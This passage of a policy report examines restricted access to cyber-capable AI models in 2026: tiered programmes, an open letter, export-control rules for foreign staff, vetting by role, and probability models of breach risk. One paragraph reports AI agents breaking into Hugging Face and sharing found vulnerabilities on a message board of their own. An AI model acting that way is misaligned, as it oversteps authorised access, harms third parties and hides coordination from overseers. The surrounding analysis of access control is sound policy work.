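| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, after a separate review | Fewer refusals on the newest general models as well, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model |
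| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a further approval and a verified security set-up | The newest specialised model |

Users with Red access can get answers to far more requests for advanced attack techniques than users with Blue access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of such requests, which included getting around a login and combining several exploits. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them, rising to 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red, answered 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor. In one example, a user asked for a program that bypasses the password store on Apple computers and decrypts Chrome browser cookies, which can keep a person logged in to websites. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

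OpenAI designed and ran this test itself. The test measured whether the models answered, not whether the code worked, and it left out the everyday work that Blue is for, such as examining malware or responding to a break-in. Blue may help much more with that work, but a defender who needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real gets almost nothing extra from it.

OpenAI has also become stricter about its newest models. In August it said both tiers were available to approved individuals and organisations, but by November individuals could no longer apply for Red. Under Blue, the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards. Independent researchers can therefore get looser safeguards only on superseded models. OpenAI's wide access is mostly to these older models, which falls short of what it promised in April.

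### How large Daybreak is beside Glasswing

By September 2026, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. The organisations included security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement agencies. A workspace is a shared company account, so one company may count more than once.

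Glasswing had about 200 members in June, a tenth of Daybreak's total, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Glasswing members received a model that the public couldn't use, while many Daybreak users may have only Blue, which loosens the safeguards on models on general sale. Red is the closer equivalent to Glasswing, but OpenAI's total doesn't separate the two tiers.

The companies also selected users differently. Anthropic looked for organisations where an attack would do the most damage, which favours large ones by design. An attack on a hospital with 50,000 patients would never put 100 million people at risk. OpenAI lets defenders apply, then checks who they are and what they plan to do. This gives small firms a chance of getting access, but OpenAI has to rely much more on those checks. Anthropic has worked in a similar way since October, when it opened its three tiers to applications.

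### The security leaders' letter

The best-known public defence of wider access is *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, an open letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. It came out on 14 June 2026, two days after the Commerce Department's order made Anthropic shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook now at the security firm Corridor, led the group of security professionals who wrote it.

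News reports give different numbers of signatories because the letter stayed open for new signatures. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 on Sunday evening, and Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026) reported more than 50 the next day. By Tuesday, AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reported more than 100. SC Media's count of 126 is the highest and includes at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. The signatories included Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer.

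The signatories wanted the government to lift the order on both models. In their view, the Amazon researchers had got Fable to do defensive work, and they said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the openly available Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same. The order therefore took a tool away from defenders who follow the rules and left attackers with plenty of others. They also asked that any future rules rest on scientific evidence and a democratic process, be enforced fairly and openly, and restrict models no more than public safety requires.

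Stamos told Axios he thought the White House had been alarmed that Fable could write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that an attacker can exploit a flaw. A criminal can use one as a blueprint, but a security team needs it to understand what to repair. Stamos said only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete attacks that run by themselves.

Some of the letter's critics also opposed the order. Davi Ottenheimer, a security industry veteran, accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, said the letter's statements "contradict each other", according to SC Media. The signatories described Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but also complained that defenders had lost the best models. Both claims can be true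 if Joshua Saxe, a signatory and chief technology officer of Abundant Security, is right that Mythos is the best model for finding bugs but only an incremental advance on existing models. In that case, defenders lost only an incremental advantage when the government took Mythos away, and the letter's warning of danger looks overstated.

Korman also pointed out that most defenders would still lack Mythos even if the government gave in, because Anthropic reserved it for Glasswing members. The letter is therefore better evidence of support for a public model with safeguards than for a longer list of Mythos users. Some signatories had an interest in the outcome. Two worked for Google and Nvidia, both Glasswing partners, and others run companies that sell security products.

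Whether the letter had any influence on the Commerce Department's partial retreat twelve days later is unknown.

### Small organisations and allied countries

Supporters of wider access also think a short list is unfair. Ten of Glasswing's eleven named launch partners were large American companies, and the eleventh was the Linux Foundation. These organisations already had some of the best security teams in the world. Hospitals, town water utilities and small suppliers usually have far less money and staff for security, which makes them easier targets. An attacker who breaks into a small supplier may then get into its larger customers' systems.

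Allied countries have a similar complaint. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports, citing a Financial Times source, that the organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from countries including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India and Japan. When the government restored Mythos 5 later that month, it approved only US institutions. A German power company runs much of the same software as an American one and faces many of the same attackers, so excluding it also leaves a gap in its allies' defences. OpenAI's Daybreak programme isn't available in every region either.

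The fairness argument is much weaker for software that many organisations share than for problems that exist in only one place, such as a badly configured network or a program that a hospital's own staff wrote. For shared software, giving access to a short list of the right suppliers may protect small organisations better than giving each of them access. If Microsoft uses Mythos to repair Windows, a rural hospital gets the benefit with its next update and doesn't need a login, a security team or money for the model.

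After recent attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, their teams checked code and system settings, wrote patches and confirmed that the patches worked, without interrupting the water supply. This shows that small public bodies can use such help, but OpenAI hasn't said how many flaws they fixed, so it's unclear how much safer it made them.

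Price can exclude a small organisation as effectively as a government list. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports that OpenAI has since offered $1 billion in credits to defenders who could not otherwise afford Daybreak. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than $1 billion, because recipients spend them on OpenAI's service at prices it sets, and some recipients may become paying customers.

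Many small organisations also have no one who could use a model like this well. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme that addresses this. Approved security firms use the models on behalf of their customers, who get the results but no access to the models. This reaches many more organisations without giving each of them a login. Even this wide approach favours some firms, because those approved have something to sell that their competitors lack. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are in OpenAI's programme and were also launch partners of Glasswing.

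The fairness argument gained support in August 2026, when 116 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter. According to OODA Loop's *We have a limited window*, the letter asked governments to fund cyber defence and make it easier for hospitals and water treatment plants to get. Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* called some of the advice sensible but compared the letter to a commercial for AI-powered protection.

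### Sellers who vet their own customers

Engadget's complaint applies to the whole case for wider access, because the companies arguing for it also sell the models. At the time of the June order, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that Reuters put at $965 billion. A company in that position gains from each new customer but would bear only part of the harm if one of them caused a disaster.

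The developers can point to sales they have turned down. Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale, though companies would surely have paid for it, and OpenAI tells customers that no contract or purchase guarantees access to Daybreak. This is good evidence that both companies accept some limits, but it doesn't show that they would reject a large customer in a doubtful case, where a commercial interest would do the most harm.

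OpenAI's main defence against the charge of bias is to use objective criteria. It compares its checks to "know your customer" rules, which require banks to establish who their clients are. But regulators inspect how banks apply those rules and can fine them, and OpenAI has described no such outside check on Daybreak. Even a small bias could affect the results, because OpenAI has to use judgement to assess an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity. Anthropic has gone further towards independent vetting by reviewing newcomers to its top tier with the US government, although that brings back the problems of secret government approval.

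Rejected applicants have little recourse. OpenAI does not give them details of the checks, and its support staff cannot overrule the result. This autumn the company admitted that its own technical error had affected verification, withdrew access from the affected individuals and asked them to reapply. One user of OpenAI's forum claims, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, to have lost Blue this way after more than a month and then failed the new check. Nobody has confirmed this account, and the new check may have been right, but the user, like SK Telecom, had no way to find out whether it was.

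The hardest problem is that verifying someone's identity reveals little about what they intend to do. OpenAI conceded this at the start of the programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), giving the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to repair the code, or may have stolen it and want to break into the system that runs it. The request for a program that decrypts Chrome cookies is just as ambiguous, since a penetration tester and a thief could word it the same way.

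OpenAI therefore adds other controls to the identity check. It monitors how people use the models and requires them to attest that they have permission for their work. It also warned in April that it might limit access for customers whose requests it cannot see, such as those who use its models through another company's platform. Someone who has shown a passport also has more to lose if caught. These measures should discourage a casual criminal, but they would do less against someone whose government protects them or someone who steals an honest user's login.

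Even an honest user may lose control of the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had set up their own message board and used it to share the vulnerabilities they found, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber took no part in this, but it accepts that any model with reduced safeguards carries a greater risk of acting against its user's wishes. It advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments and to let an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the model takes them. OpenAI "strongly" encourages the automatic review but does not require it, so each organisation it admits decides how closely to supervise the model.

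## Foreign staff: exclusion by nationality or vetting by role

A developer's employees can access more than any customer can, including unreleased models and, for a few employees, the weights. Many of them are foreign citizens. Some American politicians and investors want to keep foreigners, or at least Chinese citizens, out of these jobs. Others would hire them after checks that are stricter for more sensitive jobs. Either policy would have to comply with export law, which already distinguishes between foreign and American engineers in the same office.

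### The deemed-export rule

Suppose an Indian researcher on a work visa tests an unreleased model for an AI developer in San Francisco. If the company shows her technology that is subject to US export controls, the law treats this as an export to India, even if the technology never leaves the building. The rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. It applies to technology and to source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not to object code, the version that a computer runs.

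According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), the company needs a licence to show her a technology only if it would need one to send the same technology to India. The requirement therefore depends heavily on the recipient. In an example from Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a company might need no licence to give some information to a Canadian in Canada but could need one to give it to a South African in the United States, and giving it to a Russian in Russia might be illegal.

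Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so the rule would stop applying to the researcher once she got her green card, even though her job and her relatives in India would be the same. If she became British instead, releasing technology to her would count as an export to Britain, because the most recent citizenship counts, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons technology, are stricter. They treat a release as an export to every country whose citizenship the person holds or has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

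In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room. He is a Saudi citizen with a green card, according to Mint, so under these definitions a ban on foreign persons would not have covered him.

### Whether using a model counts as a release

The deemed-export rule applies only if the company "releases" technology to the researcher, which happens when she inspects something that reveals it or learns it in conversation or in writing. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the dangerous answers a model can give, and any use of the running model.

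The weights fit the rule best because they are the technology itself, but the company needs a licence only if the government controls them. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule that had put some weights on the control list, though the bureau's text of the regulations still includes a provision on weights produced abroad. A researcher who only types prompts never sees the weights.

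A model's answers are harder to dismiss. According to Just Security, the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers on several categories of weapons technology. Using plain questions and no tricks, the testers got information that ITAR would probably control from every model in at least one category. They did not build anything to check that the answers were correct, so the test shows only that the problem exists. It may be worse inside a developer, where unreleased models can be more capable and less guarded than public ones. If the Indian researcher got a controlled answer from such a model, her employer could have made an illegal export without meaning to, and civil liability for export violations doesn't depend on intent.

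Lawyers disagree most about whether using the model is itself a release. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay, argues that it is not. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design. When the bureau revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

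The government could reply that users can reveal a model's abilities through distillation. The essay answers that a skilled programmer can also reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rule leaves out object code. This is a persuasive reading of the regulations, but Anthropic says rivals already distil its models, so the danger is more than theoretical. The danger is much less plausible with one researcher typing her own prompts, since distillation takes an enormous number of them.

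In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the government's position that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that officials who suspect a danger can stop the export first and settle the technical argument later. That is a reasonable way to handle an emergency, but it is less helpful to a developer deciding where to place a new employee.

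### The case for exclusion

The strongest reason for excluding foreign staff is that a government can put pressure on its own citizens, or on their relatives who still live in the country. An honest employee who likes her employer may still give way when somebody threatens her parents. A background check might not reveal this risk, because it covers what a person has done so far, and the threat may come two years after she is hired.

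In January 2026 eleven US senators, including Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, applied this argument to government research. They asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, which were about to join a large federal AI programme called the Genesis Mission. According to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026), an agency story based on a report in The Epoch Times, the senators said that Chinese law obliges every citizen to support the country's intelligence work and that China's intimidation of people abroad makes vetting inadequate. About 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, were cleared to work at the laboratories in the 2024 fiscal year. The senators doubted that the Energy Department could check so many people, especially because, they said, China increasingly hides their ties to the Communist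 Party.

The point about numbers doesn't apply well to an AI developer, where only a few employees need access to the weights, but the point about coercion still does. Those employees could steal the weights themselves, which a customer with query access couldn't. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told the Washington Post that theft is the fastest and cheapest way for other countries to catch up. Infobae published the article in Spanish as *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores* (2026).

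An employee can also do harm without accessing the model weights. Amy Kremer chairs Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic oversight of AI. She said that a spy could find out what a company is working on and who its partners are. Fox News published her warning in October in *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* (Casiano, 2026). In remarks quoted by Mint, Kremer complains that AI companies face fewer federal safeguards than other industries, but she doesn't call for a ban on foreign staff, so mandatory vetting might satisfy her.

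After the arrest at OpenAI, Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia Capital, went further and argued that the industry should concentrate on hiring US citizens. In March, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had already written in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind the department's dispute with the company.

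The administration considered a general ban on access to frontier models by foreign employees of US developers, according to a report by The Information cited in Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, July 2026). Companies objected, and the executive order of early June did not include the ban. Ten days after that order, the first Commerce letter imposed much the same ban on Anthropic alone.

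These proposals would exclude different people. The senators' argument covers every Chinese citizen, including those with green cards. The Commerce letter covered a Canadian on a work visa but not a Chinese citizen with a green card, even though the Chinese government has far more power over the green-card holder. Hiring only citizens would still admit naturalised Americans whose parents live in China. If the danger is pressure on relatives, citizenship is a crude test of who is exposed to it, and each time the rule is widened to cover people it missed, it also excludes many more who pose no threat.

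### How far American AI depends on foreign talent

Developers would also lose some of their best researchers under a ban. There is no public figure for how many, and the usual estimates measure something else.

Khawam and Schnabel cite the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, which put the share of leading US-based AI researchers born or educated abroad at about 70% in July 2023. They also cite MacroPolo, another think tank, whose Global AI Talent Tracker sorts authors at leading AI conferences by where they took their first degree. According to their summary, 38% of these authors in 2024 had studied in China as undergraduates, up from 29% five years earlier, and 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions.

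Other writers use similar numbers for different groups. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), citing MacroPolo in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that more than two-thirds of the top researchers working in the United States trained abroad. Kraus (2025), in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, also gives 72%, but as the share of all elite AI researchers whose first degree is from outside the United States. The two 72% figures therefore don't confirm each other.

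None of these samples shows how many people are foreign persons under export law. Someone who came from Beijing as a student and became a US citizen in 2015 counts as foreign-educated in all of them, yet the Commerce letter wouldn't have affected her. Many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, so a high foreign-born share doesn't show that a ban on foreign nationals would lock out most of the developers' engineers. Graylin and Rosenwasser draw that conclusion from a foreign-born share of up to 70% of technical staff at the leading developers, a figure for which they name no source.

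According to Infobae, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team told an event at the Capitol in April that a significant number of the company's employees were not US citizens, and that some of them were Chinese. She gave no number, and her description would include green card holders.

Still, losing even a small share of staff could do serious damage. Rozenshtein points out that a ban might exclude the people who know how to fix the weakness that worried the government. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thought a general ban might make it illegal to develop frontier models, given how many foreigners work on them. That seems too strong, since a company could reorganise its teams, though reorganising might take months.

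A ban meant to keep secrets from China could send it dismissed researchers who know some of those secrets. Khawam and Schnabel describe China as the main alternative destination for AI talent, and it recruits actively. Kraus accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal trade secrets, but he thinks China has little left to gain from copying because it is already close behind. His argument is weaker for a model with abilities that no Chinese developer can match yet.

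Mulligan proposed a faster route to citizenship for foreign AI staff, whom she called a strategic asset. This would help companies keep them and exempt them from the deemed-export rule, but it would not address pressure on their families.

### Vetting by role

Khawam and Schnabel want developers to keep their foreign staff and control what each person can access. They would do this mainly through technology control plans, which are a firm's written rules on which staff may access controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

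An AI developer would have to change how the usual plan handles record-keeping. Most firms record who opened which file, because their controlled information is already stored somewhere. A model can produce new controlled information, so Khawam and Schnabel want developers to log prompts and outputs instead. If the Indian researcher received a controlled answer, her employer could find it, work out what had happened and report it to the government.

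The checks on each person would depend on how much harm that person could do:

| What the employee can reach | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Nothing especially sensitive, as with most staff | Immigration status, and a search for the person's name on government lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A review of the person's "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
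| Raw weights, or the means to disable a model's safeguards | A much deeper review, modelled on the one for government security clearances |

An office manager from France would need only the first check. The Indian researcher would need the second because she queries an unreleased model. The idea of substantive contacts comes from section 126.18 of ITAR, which covers certain transfers of weapons technology. Nationality alone doesn't disqualify anyone under that section. An employer can instead consider whether the person regularly travels to particular countries, stays in contact with their agents or citizens, has business or financial ties there, or otherwise behaves in a way that suggests a risk.

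If the researcher later joined the small team that can move the weights, she would face the third check, which starts with a detailed questionnaire. Reviewers would consider whether she was under foreign influence, preferred another country or had money troubles that made her vulnerable. The vetting would continue for as long as she held the job, which partly answers the objection that a threat can arise after hiring. Logs also help, because they record what she does no matter when someone starts to pressure her. Neither vetting nor logs would stop her from repeating something she had learned in a meeting.

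The contacts test is hardest to apply to the people who worry the senators most. A Chinese researcher who phones her parents every week is in continuing contact with Chinese citizens. Disqualifying everyone with such contact would ban nearly all Chinese staff, while never counting it would mean overlooking relationships that a government could exploit. Khawam and Schnabel want contacts and conduct to decide each case, but they don't say how much contact is too much.

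They also give no figures on how many thefts technology control plans have prevented. Decades of use show that companies can run these plans and still employ foreign staff, but do not show that the plans stop spies.

The article is about foreign employees, but the same reasoning applies to Americans. Someone who copies the weights does as much damage whatever their nationality, so a developer that bases its checks on potential harm has good reason to use the third check for everyone on that team.

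### Obstacles to vetting

Most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, where a law on investigative consumer reports makes discreet checks difficult. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate has to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. A spy who requested the report could learn what the investigators had missed.

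Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the developer only a recommendation. Congress could also override the California procedures for a few defined jobs. Both changes would make it easier to catch a spy but harder for an innocent employee to correct a mistake. Like SK Telecom, she would be excluded on evidence she can't see.

Licences are another obstacle, because vetting doesn't replace a licence where the law requires one. Each application can cover only one person. The employer submits that person's passport, visa and work permit, a résumé with every gap explained, and its own technology control plan. The bureau's policy is to approve the application if there is no unacceptable risk that the technology will be diverted and the employer accepts the conditions. Until the application is approved, the employer has to keep the person away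 from the controlled work.

The application form also suits a factory better than an AI developer. The employer has to identify the technology by its number on the control list and explain precisely what the employee will do with it. Under the form's instructions, "for research purposes" is too vague. A developer could describe the researcher's tests, but it couldn't list everything the model might tell her. Hoefer similarly says of the June order that officials wrote these rules for separate transfers of an identifiable item, not for a service that is always available.

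Chinese nationals face the greatest difficulty. Exceptions let employers release some technology to citizens of partner countries without a licence, but Khawam and Schnabel say that no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. The policy under ITAR, which covers weapons technology, is to refuse licences for them. Since a developer can't always tell in advance which rules a model's answer will fall under, Khawam and Schnabel would keep Chinese staff away from tests designed to draw out weapons information but let them use the model for other work. This still excludes people by nationality, but much more narrowly than the senators want.

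The government has offered to help with vetting. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued about a week before the first Commerce letter, told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect the most advanced models. The help it listed included "assisting with personnel vetting". In July, Khawam and Schnabel still described this help as a possibility, and it is not publicly known whether any developer has received it since. In September, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would require AI companies doing business with the Pentagon to tell officials how they assess their staff. Companies would still have to do the vetting themselves.

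### Foreign employees of partner companies

A foreign engineer at a bank that uses Mythos can only query the model, so she poses less risk than one at Anthropic. But she is harder for Anthropic to vet, because the bank employs her and may never have told Anthropic her name.

The Commerce Department's letter of 26 June exempted the approved institutions' foreign staff along with the institutions themselves. Otherwise an institution with 40 foreign engineers on its security team might have needed 40 applications. Anthropic would probably have been responsible for those applications. Just Security's article on model outputs argues that the developer is the exporter when it runs a model and decides who can use it.

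Relying on the employer makes sense because it knows its staff better than Anthropic or the government does. But the public doesn't know what checks, if any, the department expected the institutions to make. The published extracts of the letter don't show whether the "appropriate safeguards" it mentioned included vetting. Under Khawam and Schnabel's scheme, a developer's employee who queries an unreleased model would have a contacts review, whereas a bank employee with access to a restricted model might have had only the bank's ordinary hiring checks.

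The department soon dropped the licence requirement but left open whether the model's answers can be exports. Rozenshtein thinks the existing definition of technology arguably covers information needed to develop or use tools for cyberattacks, which could include some of what Mythos writes. If an American at the bank received such an answer and emailed it to a foreign colleague, the bank could have made a deemed export of its own. Anthropic's logs would contain only the American's prompt and the answer.

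## How risk grows with the number of authorised parties

Officials and developers spent much of 2026 arguing over whether Anthropic should give 50, 120 or 200 organisations access to Mythos. Simple probability shows how much those differences could affect risk, and why the number of organisations is often the wrong thing to look at.

### The simplest model

Suppose N organisations can use a restricted model, and each has the same probability p of a breach in a given year. A breach here means any leak, misuse or compromise that puts the model or its findings in the wrong hands. Suppose also that breaches are independent, so a breach at one organisation doesn't change the probability of a breach at another.

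One organisation gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. Two of them both do so with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all N do so with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case there is at least one breach, so the chance of that is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.5%, the chance is about 22% for 50 organisations, 45% for 120 and 53% for 150. The 0.5% is a made-up number. Outsiders don't have the data to estimate the real value, and the developers may not either, so other guesses are worth trying.

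| Organisations | At least one breach, p = 0.1% | At least one breach, p = 0.5% | At least one breach, p = 2% | Expected breaches, p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 22% | 64% | 0.25 |
| 120 | 11% | 45% | 91% | 0.60 |
| 150 | 14% | 53% | 95% | 0.75 |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 98% | 1.00 |

Cutting the list from 200 to 50 lowers the chance of a breach by 41 percentage points if p is 0.5%, but by only 13 points if p is 0.1%. If p is 2%, even a list of 50 will probably have a breach within the year, so the security of those first 50 organisations is a more urgent concern than whether to add the next 70.

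Risk grows with the length of access in the same way as with the number of organisations. Under this model, 150 organisations with access for six months carry the same 31% risk as 75 with access for a year. The length of access matters for a programme like Glasswing because a leak would do much less damage once other developers had caught up.

### Harms that happen once and harms that repeat

The last column of the table shows N × p, the average number of breaches if the same year were repeated many times. It rises in a straight line, so the 151st organisation adds as much as the first. The chance of at least one breach flattens out because it can't go above 100%. The first organisation adds 0.5 percentage points to that chance, the 51st about 0.39 and the 151st about 0.24. Later organisations are just as likely to have a breach, but it's more likely that another organisation will have had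 one anyway.

For stolen weights, the chance of at least one breach is a better measure of risk than the expected number of breaches. Once a hostile government has copied the weights, a second theft adds much less harm, though it still adds some if the second thief is a criminal gang. The expected number of incidents is the better measure for misuse, because attacks on two hospitals do about twice the damage of an attack on one. It is also better for leaked write-ups of unpatched flaws, because each partner holds different ones.

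When 150 partners already have access, adding one more therefore increases the risk of misuse as much as adding an earlier one did. It adds very little to the risk of stolen weights, because query access doesn't include the weights. For weight theft, N is the number of people at the developer and its cloud hosts who can reach the weights, and this could stay the same whether the developer has 50 customers or 5,000.

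### Unequal parties

Organisations differ in how well they protect themselves, so each has its own probability of a breach. The chance that all of them stay safe is still the product of their individual chances of staying safe. A company with a 20% risk of a breach in a year has an 80% chance of staying safe, which is about the chance that 45 ordinary organisations, each with a 0.5% risk, all stay safe. Admitting that company therefore adds as much to the chance of at least one breach as admitting about 45 ordinary organisations, and as much to the expected number of breaches as admitting 40.

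This favours removing a doubtful company, as the White House did with SK Telecom, over capping the number of companies on the list. Removal works only if officials can tell which company is the bad risk. If they can't, each company added is another chance of admitting a bad risk by mistake.

The economist Hal Varian reached a related result from a different starting point. In many systems, each person's security depends on work that others do. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, separates three cases, using the walls of a city as his example:

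- **Total effort:** the strength of the wall depends on the builders' combined work.
- **Weakest link:** the city is only as safe as the lowest point of its wall.
- **Best shot:** the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

Protecting a model from theft is mostly a weakest-link problem, because a thief needs only one careless partner. Finding flaws in shared software is closer to a total-effort problem, since one partner may find a flaw that another misses. Varian shows that when people differ in how burdensome they find effort, adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. Adding partners can therefore improve the search for flaws while weakening the protection of the model.

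Varian also finds that if everyone has the same costs and benefits, a weakest-link system doesn't get worse as it grows. In the formula above, identical organisations do add risk, because the two models describe different attackers. In Varian's model, the attacker's success depends only on the weakest organisation, so adding equally secure ones makes no difference. In the formula, every organisation gives the attacker another chance to succeed. A patient intelligence service that studies all the partners and picks the least secure may be closer to Varian's model, while criminals who send the same phishing email to everyone are closer to the formula.

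In another part of the paper, Varian lets the attacker choose how hard to try. If defence costs little relative to what the defender could lose, the attacker gives up. If attack costs relatively less, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps trying. On this account, a company's p can change. A small software firm that criminals had never noticed may become a target on the day it announces that it has Mythos.

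### Suppliers that many parties share

The formula also assumes that each partner's risk is independent of the others', which is hard to defend. Partners may share a login provider, cloud host or IT contractor, whose failure could expose them all at once. Every user of Mythos also depends on the account system of either Anthropic or a cloud provider.

Suppose that 150 organisations each have an annual breach risk of about 0.5%, and half of that risk comes through a login provider they all use. The chance of at least one breach in a year is about 31%, compared with 53% if the risks were all independent, because a single failure at the provider replaces many separate ones. The expected number of exposed organisations stays at about 0.75, but in one year out of 400, on average, all 150 would be exposed together. Developers and officials could cope with a single breach by suspending one customer,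 but a breach of every customer at once might force them to shut down the whole programme.

A shared supplier can also add to the organisations' existing risk. If the login provider has a 2% chance of failing and exposing everyone, and each organisation keeps its separate 0.5% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach rises only from 53% to 54%, but the expected number of exposed organisations rises from 0.75 to about 3.7. Measuring only the chance of at least one breach would therefore miss nearly all of the added risk.

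Black Kite's *Third-Party Breach Report 2026* (2026) examined 136 verified breaches at suppliers in 2025 and found 719 companies publicly named as victims, a little over five for each breach. Black Kite estimates that another 26,000 were affected but never named. The company sells supplier monitoring, so it has an interest in large numbers. Its sample includes only breaches already known to have involved third parties, so it can't show how often a supplier has a breach that harms none of its customers. But the findings support treating the risks to customers of the same supplier as linked rather than independent.

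### Parties that can do more harm

So far the model has counted every breach equally. To compare a stolen customer login with stolen weights, it has to include severity. Risk is then each party's probability of a breach multiplied by the harm that breach would do, summed over all parties.

Suppose 5,000 people have query access to a model, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing one unit of harm in a year. The expected harm from this group is 5 units a year. Suppose also that ten engineers can copy the weights, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm in a year. The expected harm from the engineers is 10 units a year. In this made-up example, ten people pose twice as much risk as 5,000. Removing three engineers' access to the weights would lower the total by 3 units, while removing half of the people with query access would lower it by 2.5.

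*An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) proposes a way to measure something similar for software. It counts the parts of a program that an attacker could use to cause damage: methods (functions that someone outside the program can call), channels such as network connections, and data items such as files. Each part's weight is its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker would need to use it. A function that runs with full administrator privileges counts for more than one with an ordinary user's privileges, and stricter access rules make a part count for less.

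The same reasoning applies to logins to an AI model. Loosening a partner's safeguards raises the damage potential of its login, while requiring a physical security key raises the effort an attacker needs. By this measure, a developer could double the number of logins without enlarging its attack surface if it also made each one twice as hard to abuse. However, the metric was designed for comparing software systems, and its scores are not probabilities. They may indicate that one way of giving access is more exposed than another, but they can't be used to predict the number of breaches.

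### How careless partners affect careful ones

How much a partner spends on security may depend on what the other partners do. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, studied this problem with airlines as their main example. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen, which makes screening less worthwhile. For a wide range of costs and risks, they found two stable outcomes among identical firms, one where all of them invest in protection and one where none do. In some situations, the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

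An example with invented figures shows why. A programme has 150 partners, and the government will close it to all of them if any one has a breach. Access is worth $10 million to each partner. Each has a 0.5% risk of a breach, which it can remove for $40,000.

1. If the other 149 have already paid, the partner's own risk is the only one left. Removing it saves 0.5% of $10 million, or $50,000, so paying is worthwhile.
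2. If none of the others has paid, there is a 53% chance that one of them will get the programme closed anyway. The partner's money does any good only in the other 47% of cases, so it saves about $24,000 on average. The partner keeps its $40,000.

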